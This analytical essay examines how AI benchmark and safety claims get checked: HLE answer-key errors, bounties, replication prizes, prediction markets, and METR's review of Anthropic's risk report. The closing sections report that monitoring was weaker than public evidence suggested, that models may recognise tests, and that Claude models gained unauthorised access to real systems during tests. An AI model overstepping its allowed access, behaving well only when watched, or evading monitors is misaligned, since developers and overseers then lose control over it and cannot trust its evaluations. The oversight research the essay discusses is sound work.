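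Both sides also had an interest in the outcome. FutureHouse's software had disagreed with the answer key, so FutureHouse had reason to prefer that the key was wrong. The organisers had a benchmark to defend. They argue that their rate is normal for difficult expert tests and that physicians often disagree about complex cases. This reasonably defends the contributors, but it is hard to reconcile with the *Nature* paper, which says each question has a known solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". If experts dispute 18% of the answers in a large part of the benchmark, that description is false as worded.

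### When the errors began to matter

Scale AI reported in April 2025 that models scored about the same on the cleaned set as on the old one. The models were too weak for this comparison to show how much the errors mattered. If 18% of the answer keys are wrong and models never match the wrong ones, a model that scores 8% overall gets about 10% of the sound questions right, and a model that scores 40% gets about 49% of them right. The errors lower the first model's score by about two points and the second's by about nine.

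Larger corrections in 2026 had an effect of about that size. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40.4% to 48.2% on the text-only questions, and from 19.0% to 48.9% on the ones where they had changed the question or its answer.

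These figures imply that about 26% of the questions had a fault that could affect a score, assuming the model's whole gain of 7.8 points came from the changed questions, on which it gained 29.9 points. The same calculation gives 24% to 29% for the other six models with published results. These percentages are not the share of wrong answers, because some faults were only in a question's formatting. But they suggest that the problems FutureHouse found were not confined to biology and chemistry.

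Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes two of the models they tested. They used AI models to check answers and suggest repairs, so the new answer keys may be biased towards the answers that models tend to give. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but may not remove it.

A developer that had reported its raw HLE score would have understated what its model could do. The errors affected comparisons between models less. The seven models stayed in the same order after the corrections, though Gemini 3 Pro's lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9.

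### Why the bounty missed so much

The organisers estimated that experts still disputed nearly a fifth of the answers in one large area after the bounty had ended. The most obvious explanation is that looking for errors didn't pay. If an expert needs an hour to check a question and one answer in five is wrong, finding an error takes five hours on average. At $100 an hour, the reward would have to be $500, assuming the organisers accept every valid report and nobody else gets there first. With only an even chance of being paid, the expert would want $1,000. The bounty's terms didn't specify a reward amount and allowed the organisers to pay nothing.

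The breadth of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) made qualified checkers harder to find. One sample question requires translating a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. A specialist in that script could check the answer but would find little else in the set to check, and few such specialists follow AI benchmarks. One skilled tester can search a whole product in a software bounty, but checking HLE required hundreds of specialists who would each look at a handful of questions.

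The bounty also rewarded only errors, so nobody had a reason to record that an answer was right. After it closed, there was no way to tell whether an unreported question had been checked by several experts or by none. The ban on public discussion made this worse, because participants could not build on each other's doubts. The organisers had a reason for the ban, since answers discussed online can end up in developers' training data, but they had already released the questions and answers themselves.

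Timing may also have mattered. When the bounty closed, the errors lowered models' scores by only a point or two. A year later, they lowered scores by much more, and better models could have helped find them. A question is suspect when several strong models independently give the same answer and it differs from the answer key. That test would have been much less useful in early 2025, because models got nearly every question in the set wrong.

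Finally, outsiders could search only HLE's public questions. HLE also has a private set, which the organisers describe as equal in quality and difficulty. If so, it probably has a similar share of wrong answers, which bounty hunters cannot find.

### Paying students to repeat a result

The Echo Prize pays people to repeat published results in AI safety research. Max Niederman runs it and provides most of its funding. The prize is mainly for students and other newcomers, partly because they cost less and partly to draw them into the field.

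A participant in the Echo Prize chooses from a list of results with set bounties or suggests another result. It must matter for the long-term safety of AI and be within reach of an exceptional student with realistic resources. The participant then writes a proposal for the experiment. The organisers comment on it, register it and confirm the bounty before the work begins. Afterwards, the participant submits a report with the code, the data and an account of how the method differed from the original. The organisers take about a week to accept the report or ask for changes.

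Participants are paid if the organisers accept their report, whether or not they reproduce the published result. A participant who gets a different result has to discuss what it implies but earns the same bounty.

Registering the plan in advance deals with two problems in the contests described earlier. A participant who keeps changing the test until it gives a striking answer would be departing from a plan the organisers hold. The organisers also have to say what they want before anyone starts, whereas the panel at DEF CON in 2024 changed its payment rules overnight. But every participant needs the organisers' attention twice, and Niederman is already asking for volunteers to help judge.

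The requirement that a student could do the work also limits what the prize can check. The prize works for experiments on open-weight models or through a public programming interface, but it can't check a developer's claims about an unreleased model or about thousands of hours of internal testing, however much it pays.

The prize offers less for later attempts on the same result, on the grounds that the first replication is much more informative than the second. This makes sense after a success but is more doubtful after a failure, because the replicator may be at fault. Suppose that 30% of published results are unsound, that an unsound result never replicates, and that a competent student still fails to reproduce 20% of the sound ones. One failure then raises the chance that a result is unsound from 30% to 68%, and a second, independent failure raises it to about 91%. The second attempt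 is therefore worth paying for in full before anyone tells a research team that its finding is wrong.

### Failure, success or sound work

A funder could instead pay only for failed replications, as a refutation bounty does, or only for successful ones. The choice affects how much the funder must offer and what kind of work the reward attracts.

In this example, 30% of results are again unsound. A careful student takes 20 hours to replicate a result, always reaches the right verdict and values an hour at $20. A careless student takes five hours and reports that every unsound result and half of the sound ones failed to replicate. The reward in each row just covers the careful student's time.

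| The funder pays for | Reward | Careful student earns per hour | Careless student earns per hour, if nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed replications only | $1,333 | $20 | $173 |
| Successful replications only | $571 | $20 | $40 |
| Any completed replication | $400 | $20 | $80 |

Paying only for failures is the most expensive rule and the most attractive to careless people, because it is easy to make an experiment fail. More than half of the failures the careless student reports are false alarms. False alarms are less of a problem when the challenger has to produce a working attack, as in a software bounty, or show a model doing what its developer says it cannot do.

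Paying only for successful repeats would work less well in practice than it appears to in the table. Students would choose results they already expected to hold, and anyone whose repeat failed would have a reason to try again with slightly different settings and report only the run that worked. The published record would fill with confirmations of results that few people doubted.

When a funder pays the same for either verdict, the student has no financial reason to prefer one. But the careless student still earns four times as much per hour as the careful one, so the funder would mostly get quick work if it didn't inspect what students submit. The Echo Prize asks for code and data and reviews the report before it pays.

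### A fee for looking and a bonus for finding

The ERROR programme, which the psychologist Malte Elson and colleagues launched at the University of Bern in 2024, combines a flat fee with a reward for errors. It pays reviewers to search influential published papers for mistakes, for instance in the data or analysis code, but not to repeat the experiments. Under the terms Elson described that year, a reviewer receives up to 1,000 Swiss francs for the review and more for any errors, up to 2,500 francs for the most serious. Authors who agree to the review receive 250 francs, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

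The fee makes it worthwhile to examine a paper that may turn out to be sound, and a report that finds no errors is also useful. The bonus gives the reviewer a reason to keep looking after the first hour, but also a reason to exaggerate, so somebody else needs to judge how serious an error is. Judging an error is much easier than judging a failed experiment, because the reviewer can point to the wrong line of code or the misread column and anyone can look at it.

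The main weakness is that authors have to agree to a review. Those who suspect a problem in their own work are more likely to refuse, so serious errors will probably be less common in reviewed papers than in influential papers generally. The payment to authors is too small to change this much.

HLE's organisers could have used the same design without asking anyone's permission. Having an expert check each of the 2,700 public questions once, at an hour per question and $100 an hour, would have cost $270,000. If a fifth of the answers were wrong and each confirmed error earned a $200 bonus, the bonuses would have added $108,000. The total of $378,000 is about three-quarters of what the organisers set aside to reward question writers. The checks would also have left a record of which answers an expert had checked, which the bounty could not provide.

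### What researchers already repeat for nothing

Some replication in AI safety happens without any prize. One researcher has described repeating the 2025 finding on "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained to write insecure code starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Many of the training examples used a command that gives every user full access to a file. The researcher also tried removing all of these examples and found that the effect did not depend on them. This variation is more informative than an exact repeat because it rules out one possible explanation of the original result, but the researcher mentioned it only in a comment on Twitter.

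The same researcher later spent three hours repeating parts of a paper on "subliminal learning" on the day it came out. In subliminal learning, one model picks up another's traits from training data that seems unrelated to them. The researcher also used the paper as an exercise in a workshop on programming with AI agents, and was considering using replications to test and advertise a start-up's automated research tools.

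No prize was needed to get these experiments done, but one might have helped get them written up, with code and data, where readers of the original paper would find them. Voluntary replicators also choose what interests them, which tends to be a recent, surprising paper. Prize money is better spent on an older result that many people rely on but nobody finds exciting.

### AI agents as replicators

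AI agents that can write and run code make replication much cheaper, but a successful rerun does not always show that a result is correct. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bioinfoysis Technical Report*, had an AI system audit BixBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks. The system opened the files behind each question, ran the analysis and recorded its evidence and its confidence that the stored answer was wrong. For some questions, the official code reproduced a stored answer that did not answer the question as written, so an agent that only reran the code would have reported a successful replication.

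Other problems in the audit came from choices that the question did not specify, such as which samples to exclude or what to divide by. A human replicator may write to the authors to ask, but an agent may pick an option itself and then report a failure when its number differs from the published one. If the agent read the original paper during training, it may instead pick whichever option leads to the published number. A funder who accepts work by agents should therefore ask for a list of these choices and the result under each reasonable alternative, which an agent can produce with little extra work.

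Shao and colleagues treat finding defects in a benchmark as a second measure of how good their system is. This is sensible, but it lets a developer benefit twice if the benchmark's owners accept a correction to the answer key, because the system scores higher and also gets credit for finding the error. Someone other than the developer should decide which corrections to accept.

Agents also leave the cost of judging almost unchanged. In the earlier example, a careful replication took 20 hours of a student's time, or $400. If an expert judge who charges $100 an hour needs two hours to approve the plan and review the report, the total is $600, and $10,000 pays for 16 replications. If an agent cuts the student's time to three hours, or $60, the total falls to $260 plus the cost of computing, and the same budget pays for at most 38. The funder gets little more than twice as many replications,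 even though the student's work costs 85% less, because the judge still costs $200, which is more than three-quarters of the $260.

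## Betting on which results will replicate

Even a simple replication takes an expert a few hours, so a funder has to choose which published results to repeat. Social scientists have tried to guide that choice by letting researchers bet on which results will hold up. In a replication market, the organisers decide in advance which results to repeat, and traders bet on the outcomes. In a decision market, the prices also determine which results the organisers test. Researchers have been running such markets on published experiments since 2012, so they have a track record.

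### A contract on a replication

The usual contract pays one token if a result replicates and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose the contract costs 0.50 tokens and a trader thinks the result has a 70% chance of replicating. The contract's expected value to that trader is 0.70 tokens, so the expected gain from buying it is 0.20 tokens. A trader who thinks the chance is 30% expects to gain by selling. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, until nobody with tokens left expects to profit from another trade. The price is then the group's rough estimate of the probability that the result replicates.

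The market price is only a rough estimate of the chance that a result will replicate, because traders who dislike risk or run out of tokens stop trading before the price reaches their own estimate. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) mention a debate about such caveats in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, but say researchers don't consider them critical in typical uses.

In most of these markets, traders deal with a program that always quotes a price. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, used this formula:

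*p* = e^(*s*/*b*) / (e^(*s*/*b*) + 1)

Here *s* is the number of contracts the program has sold, minus those it has bought back, and *b* sets how strongly the price reacts to trading. They set *b* at 100. Before anyone trades, *s* is zero and the price is 0.50. A trader who spends 10 tokens gets about 19 contracts, at an average of 0.52 each, and moves the price to 0.55. The trader makes 9 tokens if the result replicates and loses 10 if it doesn't. A trader who believes the result has a 70% chance of replicating would expect to gain 3.4 tokens on average.

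That trader would have to spend 51 tokens to push the price to 0.70. Each participant had 100 tokens, worth $50, to spread over 41 experiments, so no single person could set many prices. The sponsor pays for the information by covering the program's losses, which with these settings are at most 69 tokens, or about $35, per experiment.

### How often the prices were right

In *Predicting replicability* (2021), Gordon, Viganola and colleagues pooled four forecasting projects that covered 103 published findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. They counted a final market price of 0.50 or more as a forecast that the finding would replicate. By that rule, the market forecasts were correct for 75 findings, or 73%.

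Low prices predicted failure much more reliably than high prices predicted success. Only three of the 31 findings that closed below 0.50 replicated, but about a third of the others failed. The average price was 0.63, although only 49% of the findings replicated. Traders were probably too trusting, though some replications may have failed because they were too small to detect a real effect.

Predicting replication from the original p-value alone was about as accurate as using the market, and it required no traders. A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if there were no effect, so a smaller one usually means stronger evidence. Among findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less, 74% replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would therefore have been right between 72% and 74% of the time. The market prices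 still contained more information than a yes-or-no prediction, since their correlation with the outcomes was 0.58, compared with 0.46 for the two p-value groups.

The same participants had filled in a survey before trading. Their average answers were right 66% of the time, seven points below the markets, but that gap could easily be chance. The markets were clearly better, though not by much, on a finer measure, the average distance between forecast and outcome (0.38 against 0.42 for the survey).

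A newer study had weaker results. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, ran markets on classic experiments about social behaviour and decision making. The prices implied that 70% would replicate, and 57% did. Market prices and survey forecasts each predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes correctly, only two more than predicting success every time would have. The correlation between prices and outcomes was almost zero (0.08) in the first batch of 12 experiments and 0.56 in the second batch of 16, but with so few experiments that difference may be due to chance. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting one.

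Forecasters can also do no better than chance. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) cites a project that ran 22 tests of whether established theories applied in a new setting. Markets and surveys were each right half the time. This is worrying for AI because outsiders who check a developer's claim often use different prompts and tools.

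### Letting the prices choose

Holzmeister and colleagues ran the decision market with 162 traders, all of whom had a PhD or were studying for one. The 41 experiments had all appeared in one leading journal and used participants recruited online. Traders knew from the start that the organisers would repeat the 12 experiments with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the other 17.

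| Experiments | Average final price | Replicated |
|---|---|---|
| 12 highest-priced | 0.87 | 10 |
| 12 lowest-priced | 0.30 | 4 |
| 2 drawn at random | about 0.63 | 0 |

The prices in the two large groups were close to the actual replication rates of 83% and 33%. But the organisers had deliberately picked the experiments that traders felt surest about, to make any link between prices and outcomes easier to detect. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well traders can sort uncertain cases.

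A funder would probably use another rule. Holzmeister and colleagues suggest testing the lowest-priced results to find false ones, or those priced near 0.50 to learn the most. They also point out that a survey might be enough. Average survey answers had a correlation of 0.90 with the market prices and predicted the outcomes almost as well, and a survey needs no trading platform.

### Trading compared with discussion

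The largest test of these methods came from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two teams forecast whether the same 3,000 social science papers would replicate. Replication Markets used surveys and markets, while repliCATS used structured group discussion. Each repliCATS participant read a paper and privately estimated the chance that its main claim would replicate. The group then saw everyone's estimates and reasons, discussed them, and made second private estimates, which the team combined with a formula.

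*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* checked both sets of forecasts against 37 replications. On its main measure, the AUC (area under the curve), both teams had a median of 0.76. This means that, given a random paper that replicated and a random one that didn't, they gave the higher probability to the one that replicated about three times out of four. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

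The AUC measures only how well forecasts rank papers. A forecaster who gave every sound paper 0.99 and every unsound one 0.98 would have a perfect AUC but mislead anyone who read the forecasts as probabilities. It therefore helps to check how many forecasts fell on the correct side of 0.50 too. Replication Markets classified 73% of papers correctly and repliCATS 68%. The difference is about two papers out of 37, and each percentage has a standard error of more than seven points, so these results don't show which method is better.

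The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives higher success rates, 76% for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets, but these come from each method's best-performing metric. Picking the best of several metrics makes a forecaster look better, just as picking the best of several settings does for a model.

Discussion groups also forecast whether claims from COVID-19 preprints would replicate, and researchers repeated the studies behind 29 of them. Experienced participants classified 61% of these claims correctly and beginners 69%. Since 19 of the 29 claims replicated, predicting that every claim would replicate would have been right 66% of the time. The forecasts correlated only weakly with the outcomes, and the correlations were small enough to be due to chance.

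One practical advantage of discussion over trading is that participants' written reasons may help a tester decide where to look for problems. The *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset, which covers 4,000 claims, includes such reasons. A price of 0.30 shows only that traders doubt a claim.

### Forecasts by machine

SCORE also paid for three automated forecasting systems. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that all three failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that coordinated SCORE's replications, opened a public competition in 2025 to see whether other teams could do better.

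It scored entries with the Brier score, which is the average, across all claims, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the claim replicated, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the claim replicates and 0.81 if it fails. Someone who knows nothing and always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

| Round | Claims scored | Share that replicated | Teams that beat 0.25 | Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths |
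|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 of 15 | about 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

*Predicting Replicability Challenge*, from the Center for Open Science, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second, and that the best models had roughly matched earlier efforts to predict the same claims. These figures use each team's best model, so they somewhat overstate the performance a user would get if they had to pick a model in advance.

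The third round shows why the Brier score's components should be examined separately. The score combines how evenly the outcomes are split, how well the forecasts separate successes from failures (resolution), and how closely the probabilities match actual rates (calibration). Outcomes were split almost evenly in every round. In the third, the models still separated claims that replicated from those that did not fairly well, but the claims they rated as likely to replicate did so much less often than predicted. These claims came from health research, whereas those in earlier rounds came from SCORE. The teams had also seen the earlier outcomes and may have expected too many successes. With only 41 claims, some of the decline may be due to chance.

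Forecasters of AI claims could have the opposite problem, a Brier score that looks too good. If nine out of ten claims in a typical system card (a long form of model card) are true, a forecaster who always answers 0.9 scores 0.09 without knowing which claims are false. The organiser would need to report the AUC as well, or compare the score with 0.09 instead of 0.25.

People and programs can also trade in the same market. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, trained simple trading programs on 402 past replications and let them trade alongside people on 30 new ones. The mixed markets usually matched or beat markets of programs alone, though not in marketing and education. Programs could keep a market going when few people take part, but nobody has a collection of several hundred tested AI claims to train them on.

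### Paying traders when most claims go untested

All these forecasts take few resources compared with testing a claim about an unreleased model, and only a few organisations have the access to run such a test. Most claims in a market on such models would therefore never be tested, which changes what a bet is worth.

If each claim has a probability *q* of being tested and the sponsor refunds all bets on untested claims, the trader who expected to gain 0.20 tokens per contract now expects 0.20 × *q*. If *q* is 0.2, the expected gain is 0.04 tokens, which may be too little to justify reading the system card.

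If the sponsor gives no refunds, a contract on a claim with a 70% chance of passing is worth only 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. A reader who took this price for a probability would think the claim had only a 14% chance of passing.

The remedy is to raise the payout to 1/*q*, here five tokens. For a trader who believes the claim has a probability *p* of passing and pays a price *m*, the expected gain is

*q* × *p* × (1/*q*) − *m* = *p* − *m*

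which is what it would be if a test were certain. Wang and Pfeiffer prove that this payout preserves the expected gain for every possible trade, and that no other payout that is the same for all trades does.

The average is the same, but the risk is not.

| | Test certain | One chance in five |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a contract | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Payout if the claim passes a test | 1 | 5 |
| Chance of a payout, if *p* is 70% | 70% | 14% |
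| Chance of losing the 0.50 | 30% | 86% |
| Expected gain | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Many people would refuse the second bet even if they were confident about the claim. The sponsor also faces more risk. A trader who moves a price from 0.50 to 0.70 pays 51 tokens for 85 contracts. If a test is certain, the sponsor can lose 34 tokens. If the chance of a test is one in five, the contracts could pay 424 tokens and the sponsor could lose 373. Wang and Pfeiffer show that when traders can buy as many contracts as they like, the possible loss is unlimited. A sponsor can limit it by giving each trader a fixed budget, as Holzmeister and colleagues did, or by having an insurer take on part of the risk.

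Scaling up the payouts becomes absurd at SCORE's size, because a market that paid only on 37 papers drawn at random from 3,000 would have to multiply each payout by about 81.

### Why some tests need a lottery

Testing only the claim that traders doubt most, the one with the lowest price, can discourage them from pricing it accurately. Suppose claim A stands at 0.30, the next lowest claim stands at 0.40, and a trader has good evidence that A is true. Buying until the price reached 0.90 would reflect that evidence, but A would then no longer have the lowest price, so nobody would test it and the trader's contracts would be worthless. The trader does better by stopping just below 0.40, which leaves the price far too low.

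Traders have no reason to bet on a claim that nobody will test. Holzmeister and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing two experiments at random from the 17 with mid-range prices. Each had a 2 in 17 chance of selection, so the organisers paid 17 ÷ 2 = 8.5 tokens per correct contract on the two they drew, compared with one token on the 24 chosen by price.

Using a lottery to choose which claims outsiders test is useful even without a betting market, because a developer that can guess the choices can take less care with its other claims. A random draw also gives readers at least a small sample of the system card's claims that neither the developer nor its critics picked.

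### Ten claims from a system card

No replication or decision market on AI developers' evaluation claims appears to exist as of early December 2026. General prediction sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi have listed contracts on which company's model will lead a public ranking by a certain date, but these don't test whether a developer's published claims are true.

The missing kind of market could work as follows. A developer publishes a system card with ten testable claims, and a body with access to the model can afford to test only two. Before trading opens, that body writes a short plan for testing each of the ten, specifying the exact model version, the settings, the number of runs and the result that would contradict the claim. The developer may comment on the plans, as the original experimenters did in the decision market.

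Trading lasts a week, which is probably long enough. Gordon and colleagues found that prices made 65% of their eventual improvement in the first hour and 90% in just under a week. When trading closes, the body tests the claim with the lowest price and one of the other nine, drawn at random in public. A correct contract pays $1 if it is on the lowest-priced claim and $9 if it is on the drawn one. Contracts on the remaining eight pay nothing.

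Suppose the claim that a model breaks a certain rule in less than 1% of conversations is priced at 0.80. A trader who has run a few thousand conversations thinks the claim has only an even chance of passing. A contract that pays if the claim fails costs about $0.20, so 100 contracts cost about $20, ignoring how the purchase moves the price. If the body draws this claim and it fails, the trader collects $900. The trader puts the chance of that at 1 in 18, which makes the contracts worth $50 on average, for an expected gain of $30.

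If other traders also bet against the claim and it ends up with the lowest price, the body will certainly test it, and the trader has an even chance of receiving $100. The average payout is again $50, so the trader can focus on whether the claim is true without guessing which claims the body will test.

The prices may also make the two tests more likely to find a claim that fails. If three of the ten claims would fail a test, two random draws have a 53% chance of finding at least one. If the lowest-priced claim is one of those three 60% of the time, which is twice the average rate, the mixed rule has a 73% chance. If the prices contain no information, the mixed rule does as well as two random draws, so the body loses only the cost of running the market.

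Readers also get a price for each of the eight untested claims, but they could easily misread it. Traders forecast whether a claim will survive the planned test, not whether it is true. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot carry out a certain cyberattack. If there is a 40% chance that it can, and the testers would discover this only 30% of the time, the claim has a 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.88 probability of surviving. A price of 0.88 would look reassuring even though the claim had a 40% chance of being false. The body would have to publish an estimate of how likely its test is to catch a false claim, and developers would still be tempted to quote the price alone.

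Given how well surveys have done, the body could skip trading and ask 30 experts for probabilities. It could pay them according to their Brier scores on the tested claims, scaled by 1/*q* in the same way, which would reward them for reporting what they believe. If an expert believes a claim has a 70% chance of replicating, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while exaggerating to 90% gives 0.25 (lower is better).

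### Who would trade

About 65 people traded on each experiment in the decision market. A market on AI claims might not attract that many well-informed people, since many of the relevant experts work for the developers and many outside testers have signed non-disclosure agreements. A $50 endowment would not tempt many either, because a specialist who charges $100 an hour earns that much in half an hour.

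The COVID-19 forecasts suggest that traders may not need to be specialists, since beginners did about as well as experienced participants. The same paper describes a study in which members of the public correctly predicted whether a result would replicate 59% of the time after reading a description of the experiment, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. Psychology papers report that kind of evidence, such as sample sizes and p-values, but published AI results often omit even the basic settings. A market can't make up for evidence that nobody outside the company has seen, so developers would need to publish more before the prices were very informative.

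Developers' employees do have that evidence, and letting them trade would make the prices more accurate. But outsiders who keep losing to people who have seen the results will stop trading. An employee who helps write the system card could also leave in a false claim and bet against it, and a tester could bet against a claim that deserved to pass and then fail it. Chandrashekar and colleagues barred members of the replication team and asked everyone who signed up whether they had inside information, excluding one person out of 136 in the first round. Asking is probably enough when people are playing for $50. With larger sums, the organiser would have to verify identities, and an employee could still pass information to a friend.

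The developer has a reason to manipulate the market. A high price is good publicity, and it keeps a claim out of the lowest position, where it would certainly be tested. If a claim has a 30% chance of passing and is correctly priced at 0.30, raising the price to 0.70 costs 85 tokens under the formula above. The developer would lose 34 of those tokens on average, worth $17 at the rate in the decision market. Even at $10 a token, the loss would be about $340, a trivial amount for a large company.

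Other traders could earn the same amount by pushing the price back down, so a manipulator in effect rewards them for correcting it. This works only if they notice the manipulation and have tokens left. Fixed budgets and one account per person would stop a company from outspending everyone else. The random draw adds some protection, because a claim with an inflated price still has a one in nine chance of being tested.

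### Settling the bets

Who wins a contract can depend heavily on the criterion for a successful replication. In the decision market, a replication succeeded if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original, and 14 of the 26 experiments met that criterion. Another reasonable criterion is whether the new effect fell within the range predicted from the original result. Fifteen experiments met that one, but the outcome was different for nine experiments, so using it would have reversed the winners and losers of nine contracts.

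Disputes over AI claims would be at least as common, since people disagree about what counts as a jailbreak or as reasonable effort. The test plans reduce these disputes but don't eliminate them, and the body has to write ten plans to run two tests. A panel independent of both the developer and the traders would have to hear appeals.

Models also change faster than psychology experiments. The decision market closed in November 2021, but the organisers didn't finish the replications and pay the traders until October 2023 or later. An AI developer would have replaced its model several times by then. If the rules refund all bets when a model is no longer available, a developer that expects to fail can avoid the test by withdrawing the model after the draw. But counting every withdrawal as a failure would be unfair to a company that had to withdraw its model for unrelated reasons. It would be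 better for the developer to guarantee, before trading opens, that testers will have access to the exact version for long enough to finish both tests, whatever happens to the public product.

Real-money bets on events can fall under gambling law, financial regulation or both, depending on the country. The research markets avoided much of this difficulty by giving participants the money they bet, so nobody could lose their own. An organiser of a market on AI claims could do the same but would still need legal advice. The scaled payouts would make the market look more like gambling. The trader in the example loses the stake 94% of the time, mostly because of which claim the body draws, and Wang and Pfeiffer call this added risk a "lottery". Paying experts for their survey forecasts would probably raise fewer legal questions than running a market.

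## What paid outsiders cannot see, and what auditors with access can

Bounty hunters can attack only what a developer has released, and traders can use only evidence that someone has shared. In August 2026, Anthropic published an argument that catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, was unlikely. Bounty hunters and traders could check little of this argument, because it relied on internal records and covered a model that only Anthropic's staff could use. In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a review based on the confidential version.

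### What Anthropic claimed and what METR saw

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models it had on 15 July. The most capable was an internal model, Model 2, which Anthropic considered slightly ahead of Claude Mythos 5 overall. The section on misalignment makes eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Two others are that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" to have escaped notice, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if a model were misaligned.

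METR's reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's risk report, so they did not inspect logs or test Model 2. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but none of its conclusions.

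METR had seen more in earlier reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal documents and written answers and let METR interview staff. In a review of Claude Opus 4.6 the following March, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers therefore learn little about how much an auditor was able to check from seeing its name on a review.

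### Why METR agreed

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the success of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A model that can't plan and carry out a catastrophe is unlikely to cause one, whatever its aims.

They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic's argument helps explain how a conclusion can be plausible while the evidence for it is weak. Anthropic gives four arguments that hidden, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, but two of them, taken alone, make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

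Modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and each of the four arguments alone would lower the chance of hidden misalignment to 25%. Each argument then divides the odds by three, so all four together bring them to 1 to 81, a chance of about 1.2%. But if the models recognise tests and behave well in them, several of the arguments could fail for the same reason. In the worst case, all four together lower the chance only to 25%, as one would alone. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

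An assurance that rests on a model's limited capability also expires as models improve. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thought by November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, a safety margin that would once have lasted a year lasts about six months.

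The confidential version most affected METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring. It contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There is a good security reason to withhold the examples that look worst, because a detailed account of how monitoring failed could help an attacker or a model evade it. A public report can therefore be too reassuring even when the developer redacts it honestly.

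| METR's finding | Could a bounty hunter have reached it? |
|---|---|
| The risk is probably low because the models' capabilities are limited | No, but a bounty hunter could have weakened the argument by getting a dangerous ability out of a released model. Model 2 was out of reach. |
| The evidence is far from adequate for ruling out misalignment | To a large extent, by reading the public version closely. No bounty paid for that. |
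| METR's methods might not detect a higher risk | No. This is a judgement about METR's own work, and a bounty has no reward for it. |
| Monitoring is weaker than the public evidence suggests | No. It depended on examples Anthropic had withheld. |

A reward could most easily have produced the second finding. An earlier METR review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report shows what such work involves. The section relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR (2026) objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

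A bounty for refuting the conclusion would have paid nothing for any of this, since METR thought the conclusion was true. The ERROR programme pays reviewers a fee plus a bonus for each mistake they find, a design that would suit a risk report much better. A reviewer would still have needed the survey responses to find the miscount.

### What a released product leaves untested

Developers use their best models internally before selling them, and sometimes never sell them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before answering). Entrants in a public contest get neither. Even an invited contest on an unreleased model, like Anthropic's first jailbreak programme, usually tests only whether a safeguard holds and does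 not cover what staff let the model do inside the company.

Removing the safeguards can also expose behaviour that customers never see. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests built by one outside partner. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that protect the released versions. The partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

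Anthropic found three of these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, which staff came across in August while collecting material to share with METR. That set contained the fourth case, which was then seven months old. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those without finding another case as serious.

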